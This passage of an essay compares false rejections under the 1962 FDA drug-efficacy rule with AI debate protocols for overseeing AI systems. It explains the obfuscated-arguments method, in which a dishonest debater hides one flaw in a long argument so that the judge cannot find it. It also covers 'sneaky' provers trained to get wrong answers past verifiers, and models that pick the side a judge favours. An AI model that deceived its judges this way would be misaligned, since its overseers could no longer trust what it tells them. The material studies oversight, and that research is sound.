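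| Share of the fall caused by the rule | Effective drugs stopped | Doubtful drugs stopped | Selectivity | Effective share of the drugs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 26% | 69% | 2.6 | 60% |
| Half | 37% | 73% | 2.0 | 67% |
| Two-thirds | 45% | 77% | 1.7 | 70% |
| All | 56% | 81% | 1.5 | 73% |

The rule's selectivity is above 1 in every row, so Peltzman's comparison with an arbitrary quota, which would have a selectivity of 1, was too harsh. Selectivity is higher when the rule's share of the fall is smaller, because fewer blocked drugs then have to account for the same improvement in quality. But in every row most of the drugs it stopped were effective. The rule would have done more good than harm only if each doubtful drug did more than 1.5 to 2.8 times as much harm, depending on the row, as each effective drug did good.

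That seems unlikely for the average doubtful drug, because the doubtful group included drugs that worked but cost more than an equally good alternative, and the harm from those was mostly a few wasted dollars. Counting only the drugs rated ineffective makes the rule look more selective, but its results look no better. The number of new ineffective drugs fell from 4.2 a year to 0.3. If the rule caused half of the fall, it stopped 88 percent of the ineffective drugs and 39 percent of the others, a selectivity of 2.2. It would still have stopped four other drugs for every ineffective one. Stopping a few drugs as deadly as flecainide was for heart-attack survivors could outweigh losing many modestly useful ones, though these averages cannot show whether the rule stopped any.

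### Where the sum could be wrong

The flows cover 1951–62 and 1963–70, but the ratings cover only drugs introduced in 1960–62 and 1964–70. If the drugs of the early 1950s were better or worse than those of 1960–62, the first figure of 80 percent is off. The calculation also assumes that, under the old law, the drugs companies launched in the 1960s would have been as good as those they launched just before the law changed.

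The ratings use a generous definition of effectiveness. A drug counted as effective unless the AMA's summary of the literature gave some reason to doubt it, and for many drugs of that period the literature was as thin as the heart panels found. Some of the 64 drugs in the effective group probably did nothing. The later drugs, however, had better literature because they had to go through trials that the FDA would accept. Peltzman had put drugs with incomplete data in the ineffective group, even where the AMA's reviewers had not called them ineffective, so some of the improvement from 80 to 90 percent may reflect better data rather than better drugs. If so, the rule was less selective than the table suggests.

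The largest uncertainty is in the drugs that the AMA did not review, which were 31 of the 111 NCEs of 1960–62 and 19 of the 113 from 1964–70. Its book appeared in 1971, and some of the 31 earlier drugs may have been failures that doctors had already abandoned. If every unreviewed drug was doubtful, only 58 percent of the earlier drugs and 75 percent of the later ones were effective. If the rule also caused the whole fall in new drugs, it stopped 49 percent of the effective drugs and 77 percent of the doubtful ones, and slightly under half of the drugs it stopped were effective. Counting every unreviewed drug as doubtful is surely too pessimistic, since reviewers also leave out drugs for rare conditions. Even so, the AMA's ratings are consistent with the rule having stopped about as many poor drugs as good ones.

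### The drugs the FDA turned down

The calculation uses missing drugs to infer what the rule stopped. Refused applications are more direct evidence. Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, used the agency's letters and internal reviews to trace the 302 new drugs that companies first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012, excluding diagnostic products and applications withdrawn early.

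The FDA approved 151 of the 302 drugs at the first attempt and refused the rest. Companies tried again with 87 of the refused drugs, and 71 had won approval by June 2013, after a median delay of 435 days. The longest delay was about six and a half years. Wang, Avorn and Kesselheim (2013), in *Clinical and Regulatory Features of Drugs Not Initially Approved by the FDA*, found a similar refusal rate among drugs that the agency's outside advisers reviewed in 2007–2009, with 27 of 52 refused in the first round.

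The FDA later approved at least 71 of the 151 drugs it had refused, or 47 percent. These 71 can't all be counted as false rejections, because the claim the agency accepted was not always the claim it had refused. In 24 of the refusals, for example, the right dose was in doubt, and a company that came back with a different dose was in effect making a new claim. But the 80 drugs that were never approved probably include some that worked. Sacks and colleagues say that many drugs fail because the information is too poor to judge them, not because they are unsafe or ineffective.

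The reasons for refusal tell more than the totals.

| Problem in the first application | Drugs, of 151 refused |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the dose | 24 |
| The trial measured an outcome that didn't show a real benefit | 20 |
| Results differed between the outcomes measured | 20 |
| The drug beat a placebo but fell short of the standard treatment | 20 |
| Results differed between trials, sites or groups of patients | 17 |
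| The trial tested the wrong kind of patient | 11 |

A single drug could have several of these problems. The 20 drugs that did better than a placebo but worse than the standard treatment worked, as their makers claimed, but the FDA still had a good reason to refuse them, because the threshold for approval should be high when patients already have a better treatment. These refusals are false rejections on a strict definition, but they probably did patients little harm. The objections to the outcomes trials measured are easier to defend after the heart-rhythm drugs, which the FDA approved for their effect on electrocardiograms.

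In 23 of the refusals, the FDA was satisfied with both safety and efficacy and objected only to the manufacturing or the label. These drugs had met the standard of proof, so their delay was due to other parts of the approval process rather than the efficacy requirement.

Efficacy problems were more common among the drugs that the FDA never approved (61 of 80) than among those it approved later (28 of 71). Safety problems were about equally common in both groups (43 of 80 and 37 of 71). The natural explanation is that doubts about efficacy were usually well founded, since companies with a drug that worked could answer them with another trial. But another efficacy trial is expensive, so some companies may have given up on drugs that worked. The figures fit both explanations, and they can't be used to calculate the rule's selectivity because the FDA's own later decision is the only test of which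 drugs were good.

The first-round approval rate was 68 percent for drugs with priority review and 40 percent for the rest. It ranged from 72 percent for cancer drugs to 31 percent for lung and allergy drugs. These differences are consistent with reviewers already accepting weaker evidence for worse diseases, though cancer drugs may simply have shown their effects more clearly.

Refusals account for only a small share of the drugs that fail. Sacks and colleagues cite an estimate that one in six drugs entering clinical trials wins approval. If about three-quarters of the drugs that companies submit are eventually approved, as in their own sample, then of every 100 drugs that enter trials, about 77 never reach an application, 6 get a final refusal and 17 reach patients. The FDA's letters do not record any effect the rule had on those 77.

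This also limits what can be learned from the refusal letters the FDA has published since 2025. Outsiders can now check the agency's reasons for each drug without relying on researchers with access to its files. A letter can show whether the agency objected to the drug, the trial or the factory, which helps in counting how many refusals were for lack of evidence. But finding out whether the drug worked requires running the trial the FDA asked for, and the refusal makes it less likely that anyone will pay for it.

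### Uses that need no proof

Doctors can prescribe an approved drug for uses that the FDA has not approved, though the company can't advertise them. Nobody has to prove first that the drug works for these off-label uses, so they are regulated much as new drugs were before 1962. If the 1962 efficacy requirement mostly blocks true claims, most off-label uses should turn out to work when tested.

Heart-attack survivors allow an unusually close comparison, because doctors could give them either of two kinds of drug without proof for that use. Doctors had good theoretical reasons for both. Trials later showed that beta blockers, such as propranolol, prevented deaths in these patients, while flecainide turned out to cause them. By Gieringer's account, doctors were slow to adopt propranolol, but drugs like flecainide were in common use by the time of the heart-rhythm trial.

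On this evidence, letting doctors decide would not have separated the good claim from the bad one, and a rule that demanded proof for both uses would have been right about only one of them. Other cases favour looser rules more. Doctors could prescribe thalidomide for multiple myeloma during the eight years before the FDA approved it for that cancer. Off-label prescribing gave those patients most of the benefit that the narrow approval would otherwise have denied them.

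A few famous cases can't establish an error rate, though. They are famous because someone ran a large trial and got a striking result, and most off-label uses have never had a large trial. To measure selectivity this way, a researcher would have to draw a random sample of off-label uses before anyone knew whether they worked, then follow or pay for trials of all of them. The proportion that worked would be a fair estimate of the share of claims the rule would have wrongly rejected.

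Even that estimate would make a world without the rule look better than it would be. A drug in off-label use has already passed trials for another use, so doctors know how much of it patients can tolerate and that it has some effect in the body. The ban on advertising off-label uses also means that a company can't promote a weak use as hard as it could before 1962. Peltzman accepted that the ban might not prevent every unapproved use, but he thought it made information about new drugs more expensive and probably scarcer, which was a loss to buyers if the information was sound. Without advertising, doctors learn about off-label uses from colleagues and journals, and the uses they adopt are probably better on average than the claims companies would make for new drugs if nobody required proof.

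## Which true claims AI debate protocols reject

Nobody can predict which working drugs the FDA will keep off the market. The rules of AI debate, however, are exact enough for researchers to prove which true claims are sure to win, and the remaining true claims are the ones that might lose.

Early experiments revealed a way for a false claim to win, and much of the theoretical work since then has aimed to prevent this.

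### An error that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems in which people stood in for the AI systems. The judges had passed a test of careful reasoning, but each had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they needed the debaters' help. The debater defending the wrong answer could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

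Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has managed to factor. A quick test proves that it is composite, meaning it is a product of smaller numbers, but doesn't reveal those numbers. In a slightly tidied version of the example, a dishonest debater says the number is prime. She picks a point X and claims that the number has no factor below X and that it has none between X and its square root. If both claims were true, the number would be prime. One of them is false, but if she chooses X well, each is equally likely to be the false one.

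If the rules require the critic to say which claim is wrong, he has to guess, because he knows only that one of them is. She splits the claim he picks in two in the same way, and he guesses again. They would need about a thousand rounds to reach a range short enough for a judge to check. If he guesses wrong even once, the judge finds no factor in the last range, and the false claim wins.

The trick also works outside number theory. To defend any false claim F, a debater can pick a statement A that is about 50 percent likely to be true, then argue for "A" and for "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, because if A is true then the second is false, and otherwise the first is. She can split each of them again in the same way, and after 20 rounds there are about a million small claims, only one of which is false.

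Barnes and Christiano doubted that the RSA example would fool anyone, since an honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor proves little. But they thought they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied, and the honest arguments looked much like the obfuscated ones. One honest argument had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a step to favor the honest side.

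Whether a long argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees one debater say it is probably sound and another say it contains an error somewhere. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated one. A rule that accepts an argument until someone finds the error will accept both kinds, and a rule that accepts only arguments someone can check will reject both.

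### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol that puts the burden on the claimant by making it write out every step of its argument. The critic names one step it thinks is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. The judge can also question separate copies of the debaters that haven't seen the rest of the debate, which makes it hard for a dishonest debater to stay consistent.

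In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater does only slightly more work than it would take to solve the problem alone, and the judge needs a fixed number of human judgements however long the argument is. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Obfuscation fails because the critic can read every step.

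People don't always give the same answer, so the protocol has a second version for uncertain judgements. The paper's example is a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The claimant leaves out one study and says there is a 75 percent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic objects, the judge asks a group of people, and the claimant wins if close to 75 percent of them see the flaw.

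This version works well only if small shifts in people's judgements cause only small shifts in the final answer. K measures this sensitivity. If K is 1, changing the probability of every human answer by one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by at most about one point. With the proof's constants, K = 1 means the claimant must predict human opinion to within 1/600, and the judge must collect about 20 million opinions to check. The constants were not chosen to keep these requirements low, but the paper concedes that its model may overestimate how well debaters can predict people.

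Researchers are still working on these protocols. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds a rule that lets the critic challenge drift over a run of recent steps as well as an error in a single step. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies similar savings with one prover and no opponent.

A true claim loses in doubly-efficient debate when its full argument is too long to write. A programmer may have good reason to believe that a large program works, but to win she would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts can justifiably be 90 percent confident in far more claims than they could prove step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time. Drug companies face a similar burden of paperwork, but an argument in debate may be too long to write on any budget.

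### Making the claimant find the critic's mistake

To avoid writing out the whole argument, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) return to splitting claims into subclaims in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater, the prover Alice, splits the claim. The other, the estimator Bob, says how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to identify the false one, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. If neither of them can find an error, Bob wins.

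In July 2026 they revised the paper to correct the main theorem and the definition of stability it relies on. In the revised version, a debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. The computer draws yes or no at random with Bob's probability, and Alice earns a small starting reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims, with a fixed rule for working out whether the claim is true from whether they are.
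3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. The computer draws one combination and applies the rule to it, which gives a new yes or no for the claim.
4. If Bob's probabilities for the subclaims don't fit his earlier probability for the claim, Alice earns the difference on average, provided she predicted its direction. If she predicted the wrong direction, she loses that amount.
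5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. When the claim is small enough for a person to judge, the judge rules on it. Alice earns or loses the gap between the ruling and Bob's probability, depending on whether she named the right direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In each round her reward is:

stake × direction × (result − Bob's earlier probability)

The direction is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The result is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The stake is 1 in the last round and smaller by a factor of ρ in each earlier round. The designer sets ρ in advance.

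### A debate about thirty studies

Suppose the claim is that most of 30 published studies find that a drug works, which is true because 20 of them do. The designer sets ρ to 4, and Alice needs to split the claim only once, into one subclaim per study. The starting reward is then 1/16, and the stake is 1/4 in the round where she splits the claim and 1 in the judge's round.

If Bob is honest, he puts the probability at 1. Alice gets 1/16, or 0.0625, and nothing more.

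If Bob says 0.2 instead, Alice's expected starting reward falls to 0.0125. She says that his probability is too low and splits the claim. If Bob then tells the truth about the studies, he contradicts his 0.2, and Alice earns a quarter of the 0.8 difference, which is 0.2. He could instead stay consistent with 0.2 by casting doubt on the studies. He loses least by giving each of the 20 favorable studies a 20 percent chance of being wrong, with the errors falling on five studies at a time. Alice then picks one of those studies, the judge reads it and finds that it supports the drug, and she earns 1 − 0.8, which is also 0.2.

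Either way she ends up with 0.2125, more than three times what she would have got if Bob had been honest. Bob can't profit by doubting a true claim here, because he loses more in a later round than the doubt saved him at the start.

The same rules deal with the obfuscated argument for F. Bob gives F a probability of zero. When Alice splits it into "A" and "if A, then F", he says that exactly one of the two is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He can therefore give each subclaim a probability of 0.5 without contradicting himself. After 20 rounds, he gives the remaining subclaim a probability just short of 1. If the judge finds it true, as almost always happens, Alice gains about a millionth of a point. About once in a million debates, she has picked the false one and loses almost a full point, so on average she gains nothing from lying.

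### What the theorems promise

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. Completeness says that an honest prover can win with a true claim, and soundness says that a dishonest one can't expect to win with a false one. If Alice has to split the claim d times, the results in plain terms are:

| | Condition | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Alice can answer every subclaim that might come up, and the argument is stable | An honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does |
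| Soundness | None on the argument | For any Alice, some Bob of comparable strength can hold her average reward to about (share of her answers that are right) × 1/ρ^(d+1) |

Together these should make honesty Alice's best strategy, because her reward can't exceed the honest level by more than a small margin, and wrong answers lower it. The margin shrinks as Bob does more computing.

The soundness result is weaker in practice than it looks in the table. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists but not how to train one, since the procedure that constructs him needs the true answers. The computing he needs also grows with the number of subclaims in a split, by a factor of about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion billion for twenty. The designers therefore assume that Alice splits each claim into only a few parts, and thirty studies at once would be far too many. Bob also has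 to know roughly what Alice knows. In a discussion of the paper, Irving said that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

Soundness doesn't require stability, however, so the authors consider the protocol safe to use even when nobody is confident that the arguments are stable.

### Claims with subclaims the AI can't answer

Completeness fails if Alice knows the answer but can't answer the subclaims that would prove it. Barnes and Christiano thought that people know things in broadly two ways, by reasoning step by step and by learning patterns from data, and that debate verifies only the first kind of knowledge. Barnes later said that a physicist who has worked on many similar problems may reject an approach because it feels messy. That feeling may be reliable, but it doesn't break down into smaller claims that a judge can check.

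She also mentioned unsupervised translation, in which a system learns to translate without seeing any examples of translated text. The system might translate a sentence correctly but be unable to justify the translation to a person who doesn't know the language. A rule that rewards only provable claims would give it no credit for that translation.

A true claim can also lose if people consistently misjudge one step of the argument for it. Human judgement settles the last round, so an honest Alice loses when the debate reaches that step. Under the theorems' definition, the right answer is the one that follows from human judgements, so this loss isn't an error, but a designer who cares about the truth should count it as one.

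### Claims that depend on every step

The other condition is stability, which limits how much small doubts about the subclaims can affect the conclusion. An argument is stable for a given ρ if, whenever Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, his probability for the conclusion is off by at most ρ × ε. This has to hold however he combines his doubts.

Every subclaim supporting the claim about the 30 studies is true, as is every subclaim of a conclusion that needs all 20 of its subclaims, but Bob gives each one a probability of only 0.95.

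| | Needs all 20 subclaims | Needs most of 30 studies, and 20 agree |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the conclusion if the doubts are independent | 36% | More than 99% |
| Lowest probability Bob can defend | 0% | 80% |
| Smallest ρ for which the argument is stable | 20 | 4 |

The 36 percent is 0.95 to the 20th power. The 0 percent applies if exactly one of the 20 subclaims is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 95 percent chance of being true, but the conclusion has none. The studies withstand the same amount of doubt because Bob has to overturn five of them at once to remove the majority. The paper gives the value of 4 for a two-thirds majority and uses it to argue that empirical science and legal arguments are often stable.

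Suppose the designer sets ρ to 4 and Alice honestly claims a conclusion that needs all 20 subclaims. Bob says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each subclaim a 0.95 chance of being true and the conclusion no chance. Alice gets no starting reward, and she gets nothing from the next round because Bob hasn't contradicted himself. In the last round, the judge finds that the subclaim she picked is true, and she earns 0.05. If she had wrongly agreed with Bob that the conclusion was false, she would have earned 0.0625 at the start. If each subclaim also needs 20 smaller ones, she earns 0.0025 for the true answer and at least 0.0156 for the false one.

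Alice knows that all 20 subclaims are true, but the rules let her demonstrate only one, and Bob is nearly right about any single one.

The designer could set ρ to 20 so that this argument counts as stable, but the guaranteed reward would shrink. If Alice has to split a claim three times, the reward is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/160,000 when ρ is 20. A smaller reward for honesty takes more debates to train on, and once ρ is as large as the number of subclaims, the protocol is no better than checking subclaims at random. So these claims are lost because accepting them would take too many debates, much as companies abandon some drugs because of the cost.

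Part of this loss may be unavoidable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies the same notion of stability, which mathematicians call fractional block sensitivity. It presents a new protocol and proves a lower bound, a limit that protocols can't do better than. If the limit applies to the debates people want to run, better rules could recover only some of the fragile true claims.

### Ways to rescue fragile claims

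An argument that needs every subclaim can become stable if each one has enough independent evidence. Suppose each of the 20 subclaims has three independent pieces of evidence, each 95 percent reliable, and the majority decides. The chance that all 20 majorities are right is 86 percent, compared with 36 percent when each subclaim has only one piece of evidence. With five pieces each, it is 98 percent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, using a majority-voting method that goes back to John von Neumann.

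This remedy weakens the guarantee that false claims lose. The protocol doesn't check whether the pieces of evidence are independent, and if they aren't, a dishonest Alice could present the same mistake three times and win. Drug regulators have a similar problem when a company submits two trials with the same design flaw. Someone has to judge independence by other means, and the paper leaves open whether people can do this reliably.

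They also suggest treating mathematical claims separately. A proof fails if any one step fails, which makes it about as unstable as an argument can be, but a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Debate could then handle the claims that depend on weighing evidence. This would probably recover many true mathematical claims, but it wouldn't help with long chains of reasoning about the physical world, like those in the 2020 experiments.

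### How many true claims qualify

The completeness theorem allows each of its two conditions to fail on some share of questions. If each can fail on up to 10 percent, the theorem guarantees an honest reward on at least 80 percent of questions. It gives no guarantee for the rest, though some true claims there may still win, for instance because Bob doesn't think to doubt them in the most damaging way.

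The paper also proves a result about training, which concerns equilibrium, the point at which neither debater can gain much by changing strategy. This result requires the conditions to hold on almost every question. With ρ at 4 and three splits, guaranteeing that Alice answers at least 95 percent of questions correctly requires each condition to fail on no more than about one question in 25,000. The requirement is this strict because the guaranteed reward for honesty is only 1/256, while the proof allows for Alice losing up to a full point on a question where a condition fails. A few such questions could outweigh her gains from all the others.

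That condition is sufficient, and training might work with far more exceptions. But the mathematics doesn't show how many questions meet the conditions. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain summary of the original paper, acknowledges that it is unresolved whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Some experiments test what language models lose when their answers have to be easy to check. These give some indication, but they don't measure stability.

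Developers would at least get a warning, because the theorems predict how much Alice should earn on average if she is answering honestly and the conditions hold. A lower average would show that something had gone wrong, but not which of the failed claims were true.

### Why the designers accept the loss

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that they need stability only for usefulness, not for safety. If a true claim loses, people go without an answer the AI could have given them, but if a false claim wins, training teaches the AI to deceive its judges, who may not notice. In terms of the L/(L + B) threshold, Brown-Cohen and colleagues take L to be much larger than B and set a high standard of proof.

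These rules also make it hard to avoid rejecting some true claims. A true conclusion that depends on 20 subclaims and a false one with a single flaw hidden among its 20 lead to almost the same debate. Bob gives the same probabilities in both, and the judge checks one subclaim and nearly always finds it true. Any rule that used only this evidence and accepted the true argument would also accept the false one 19 times in 20. The FDA, by contrast, can usually ask for a larger trial that separates a working drug from a useless one.

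This reasoning is sound when nobody knows where the flaw would be, but it is weaker when an honest Alice knows that all 20 subclaims are true and could defend each one. Letting the judge check more subclaims would work for 20 but not for the thousands that a long argument can contain, and debate is meant to save the judge that work.

### Barnes's objection

Barnes commented under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that she admired the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the paper's title a bit misleading and said the protocol didn't solve the examples from 2020. The difficulty, she said, had always been to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, and a judge can avoid being fooled without a new protocol by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Irving agreed with her first comment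 and said his team hoped to run more experiments with people and build sets of test questions that probe for obfuscation.

Barnes is right that the protocol leaves her original problem unsolved, since the honest physics arguments from 2020 were long and an error in any of many steps could invalidate them. But the protocol does better than ignoring every suspicious argument, because it rewards stable arguments that are too long for anyone to read in full. How much better depends on how common those arguments are. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments could have built more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

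Part of her objection applied to the 2025 definition of stability. As she understood that definition, a conclusion's error had to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims, which ruled out any argument in which errors add up. The 2026 definition lets the error grow by a factor of ρ, so it admits some of those arguments, but the reward for honesty is lower.

She would prefer a protocol that could tell whether the debaters would have found an error if one existed. When two capable debaters search a proof that a test for prime numbers works, they understand the mathematics well enough to spot a false step, so finding none is good evidence that the proof is right. When they search for the factors of RSA-2048, finding none is almost no evidence that there are none. A judge who could tell these cases apart could accept long, fragile arguments that the debaters understand. In the physics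 debates, though, the honest debater often couldn't convince the judge that an error would have been easy to find.

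## Estimating how often a debate rule would reject true claims

The theorems about debate identify true claims that are sure to win, but they don't give the share of true claims that would lose in practice. Only experiments can measure that share, and researchers have run several since 2024. The drug record is still useful for deciding where to look for true claims that were rejected and whether a given error rate is too high.

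### Where true claims would go missing

Patients can lose the benefit of a true claim in four ways, and debate has a version of each.

| Loss | Drugs | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The FDA finds the evidence inadequate | The judge rules against a true answer |
| Delay | Trials and review take years | The answer wins only after a longer argument or repeated debates |
| Abandonment | The company drops the drug before the trials | Training teaches the model to stop giving the answer |
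| Narrowing | The FDA approves fewer uses than the drug merits | The debater retreats to a weaker claim |

Delay probably matters least in debate, because a debate between AI systems takes minutes. Narrowing a claim can be harmless, but not always. For example, a debater might claim only that a program passes certain tests when it could truthfully have claimed that the program has no security flaw. The weaker claim is true but less useful to someone who needs to know about flaws.

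Abandoning a true claim in debate could do more damage than abandoning a good drug. A company that drops a good drug leaves patients where they were, but a debater that must answer yes or no may switch to the false answer if it can't defend the true one. When Alice's conclusion needed all 20 of its subclaims, she earned more reward by agreeing with Bob that it was false than by defending the truth. If training included many such questions, she would learn to say no when the answer was yes. This happens only on questions where Bob is wrong too, and a good enough Bob would keep false answers from earning more reward on average.

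### The price of a checkable answer

An early measurement of abandonment comes from a method related to debate. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large language model, the prover, to solve grade-school math problems in a way that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the prover in two roles, rewarding it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and with wrong solutions in the "sneaky" role.

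The reward that worked best put the burden of proof on the prover. If the verifier scored a solution no higher than the average of the prover's attempts at the same problem, the prover got −1, even if the solution was correct. The team also tried a reward that, in the helpful role, always ranked a correct solution above a wrong one, but training went worse.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) compared a prover trained to write checkable solutions with one trained only to get the right answer. The second became more accurate, but its solutions became hard to follow. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimized ones. The checkable prover's solutions stayed easy to judge, but its accuracy rose only half as much. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*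 (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the checkable prover's accuracy at about 60 percent and the other's at about 80 percent. On those figures, making answers checkable lost about a quarter of the correct answers, a loss researchers call the legibility tax.

Kirchner and colleagues warned that they might have overstated the loss, because their prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution so that it can be checked.

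Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. They trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a verifier without changing the answers. If the solver's answer was wrong, they penalized the translator for making it convincing. On 1,024 test problems, the untrained model got 9.6 percent right, the trained solver 57.0 percent, and the translator 56.9 percent. A prover trained by a method like the 2024 one got only 22.3 percent.

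The 22.3 percent probably exaggerates the tax, since that prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee name this as another possible main cause of the gap. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. The 56.9 percent is the share of correct answers, not the share a judge would accept.

Grade-school math is also the easiest case for a translator, because every correct answer can be supported by a short argument. A physicist who rejects an approach because it feels messy may have no such argument to translate. So the tax looks avoidable where a short proof exists, but these experiments don't measure it in other cases.

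A debater may also drop its own view before the debate starts. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four language models 300 moral and other subjective questions, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently when the wording changed. They then told each model about a judge who would probably disagree with its answer, and let it choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side, although they were more persuasive when defending their own answers. This resembles a company choosing its products by guessing what the regulator will like. But the questions had no correct answers, so the study cannot show how many of the abandoned positions were true, and the researchers did not train the models on the results.

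### Correct answers that judges reject

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured rejections directly. A strong model, the proposer, wrote solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. For each solution, a second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed, and the two argued for two rounds. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers could check every verdict because the programs had tests and the puzzles had known answers.

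They report each kind of error as a share of all solutions. The table converts those figures into the shares of correct and wrong solutions that the judge rejected, assuming that the proposer was right equally often with and without debate. "Alone" means that the judge saw only the problem and the solution.

| Proposer and judge | Correct solutions rejected, alone | After debate | Wrong solutions rejected, alone | After debate |
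|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 17% | 0% | 64% | 78% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 35% | 1% | 60% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 6% | 5% | 35% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 5% | 5% | 60% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 21% | 12% | 68% | 57% |

Debate never noticeably increased how often judges rejected correct solutions, and on the puzzles it nearly eliminated such rejections. Even the weakest judge was about five times as likely to reject a wrong solution as a correct one. For the 1962 drug rule, that ratio was between 1.5 and 2.6.

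However, these judges were not applying a burden-of-proof rule like the FDA's. In a code debate that Elasky and colleagues reproduce in full, the judge was told not to mark a solution wrong without a specific input on which it failed, but only had to check one nontrivial example to mark it correct. The burden was mostly on the critic, much as it was on the government when it prosecuted false drug claims before 1962. Such a rule would probably reject few true claims and accept many false ones, and the judges did accept between a fifth and a half of the wrong solutions.

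An experiment with a stricter standard produced very different errors. *VeRA* (2026), on producing verified reasoning data for AI systems, compares a debate among AI agents with a single judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Both had to classify 195 candidate answers to 58 problems, and the published error rates imply that 58 of the answers were correct and 137 wrong. Over three runs, the average results were:

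| | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected, of 58 | 27.7 (48%) | 21.0 (36%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 137 | 24.7 (18%) | 3.0 (2%) |

So a debate that let through almost no wrong answers still rejected more than a third of the correct ones. Some were rejected because the solution was very hard to check, others because the agents raised mistaken mathematical objections, and the rest because the evidence was mixed and fell short of the threshold for acceptance. A burden-of-proof rule causes the first and third kinds of rejection even when nobody makes a mistake.

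Like a larger drug trial, debate reduced both errors at once and used more evidence. It took up to 25 model calls per answer, while the judge took one. Part of the improvement may come from the extra checking rather than the arguing.

The two experiments used different tasks and models, so the difference between 5 and 36 percent can't all be due to the standard of proof. The *VeRA* problems may have been harder to check. Still, anyone who quotes a false rejection rate for debate should say who bore the burden of proof.

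Judges are also more likely to reject some correct answers than others. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, found that 60 to 65 percent of the three best judges' mistakes were accepting wrong answers. They sometimes rejected correct answers to competition math problems because the solution used uncommon notation or an unusual derivation. A rule enforced by such judges would reject true claims most often when the work was original.

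### The drug figures applied to debate

Whether a debate rule is too strict depends on its false rejection rate, on how many of the claims are true, and on how much harm each kind of error does. If the 1962 rule caused the whole fall in new drugs, it stopped 56 percent of the effective ones and 81 percent of the doubtful ones. A debate rule with the same rates would reject 56 percent of true claims and 81 percent of false ones.

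If 80 of 100 claims are true, the rule refuses 44.8 of the true ones and 16.2 of the false ones, so 73 percent of the refused claims are true. If only 20 are true, it refuses 11.2 true claims and 64.8 false ones, so only 15 percent of the refused claims are true. The rule's error rates are the same in both cases, so whether it looks sensible depends on how many of the claims are true.

Refusing a claim is right when its chance of being true is below L/(L + B), where L is the harm from accepting a false claim and B is the benefit lost by rejecting a true one. In the first case, a refused claim has a 73 percent chance of being true, so refusing it is right only if L is at least 2.8 times B. The rule accepts 35.2 true claims and 3.8 false ones, so if L is more than 9.3 times B, the false claims do more harm than the true ones do good. The rule is therefore worth using only when L is between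 2.8 and 9.3 times B. Below that range it would be better to accept every claim, and above it to accept none.

| Claims that are true | Refused claims that are true | Accepted claims that are true | Range of L/B in which the rule is worth using |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | 90% | 2.8 to 9.3 |
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 0.7 to 2.3 |
| 20% | 15% | 37% | 0.17 to 0.58 |

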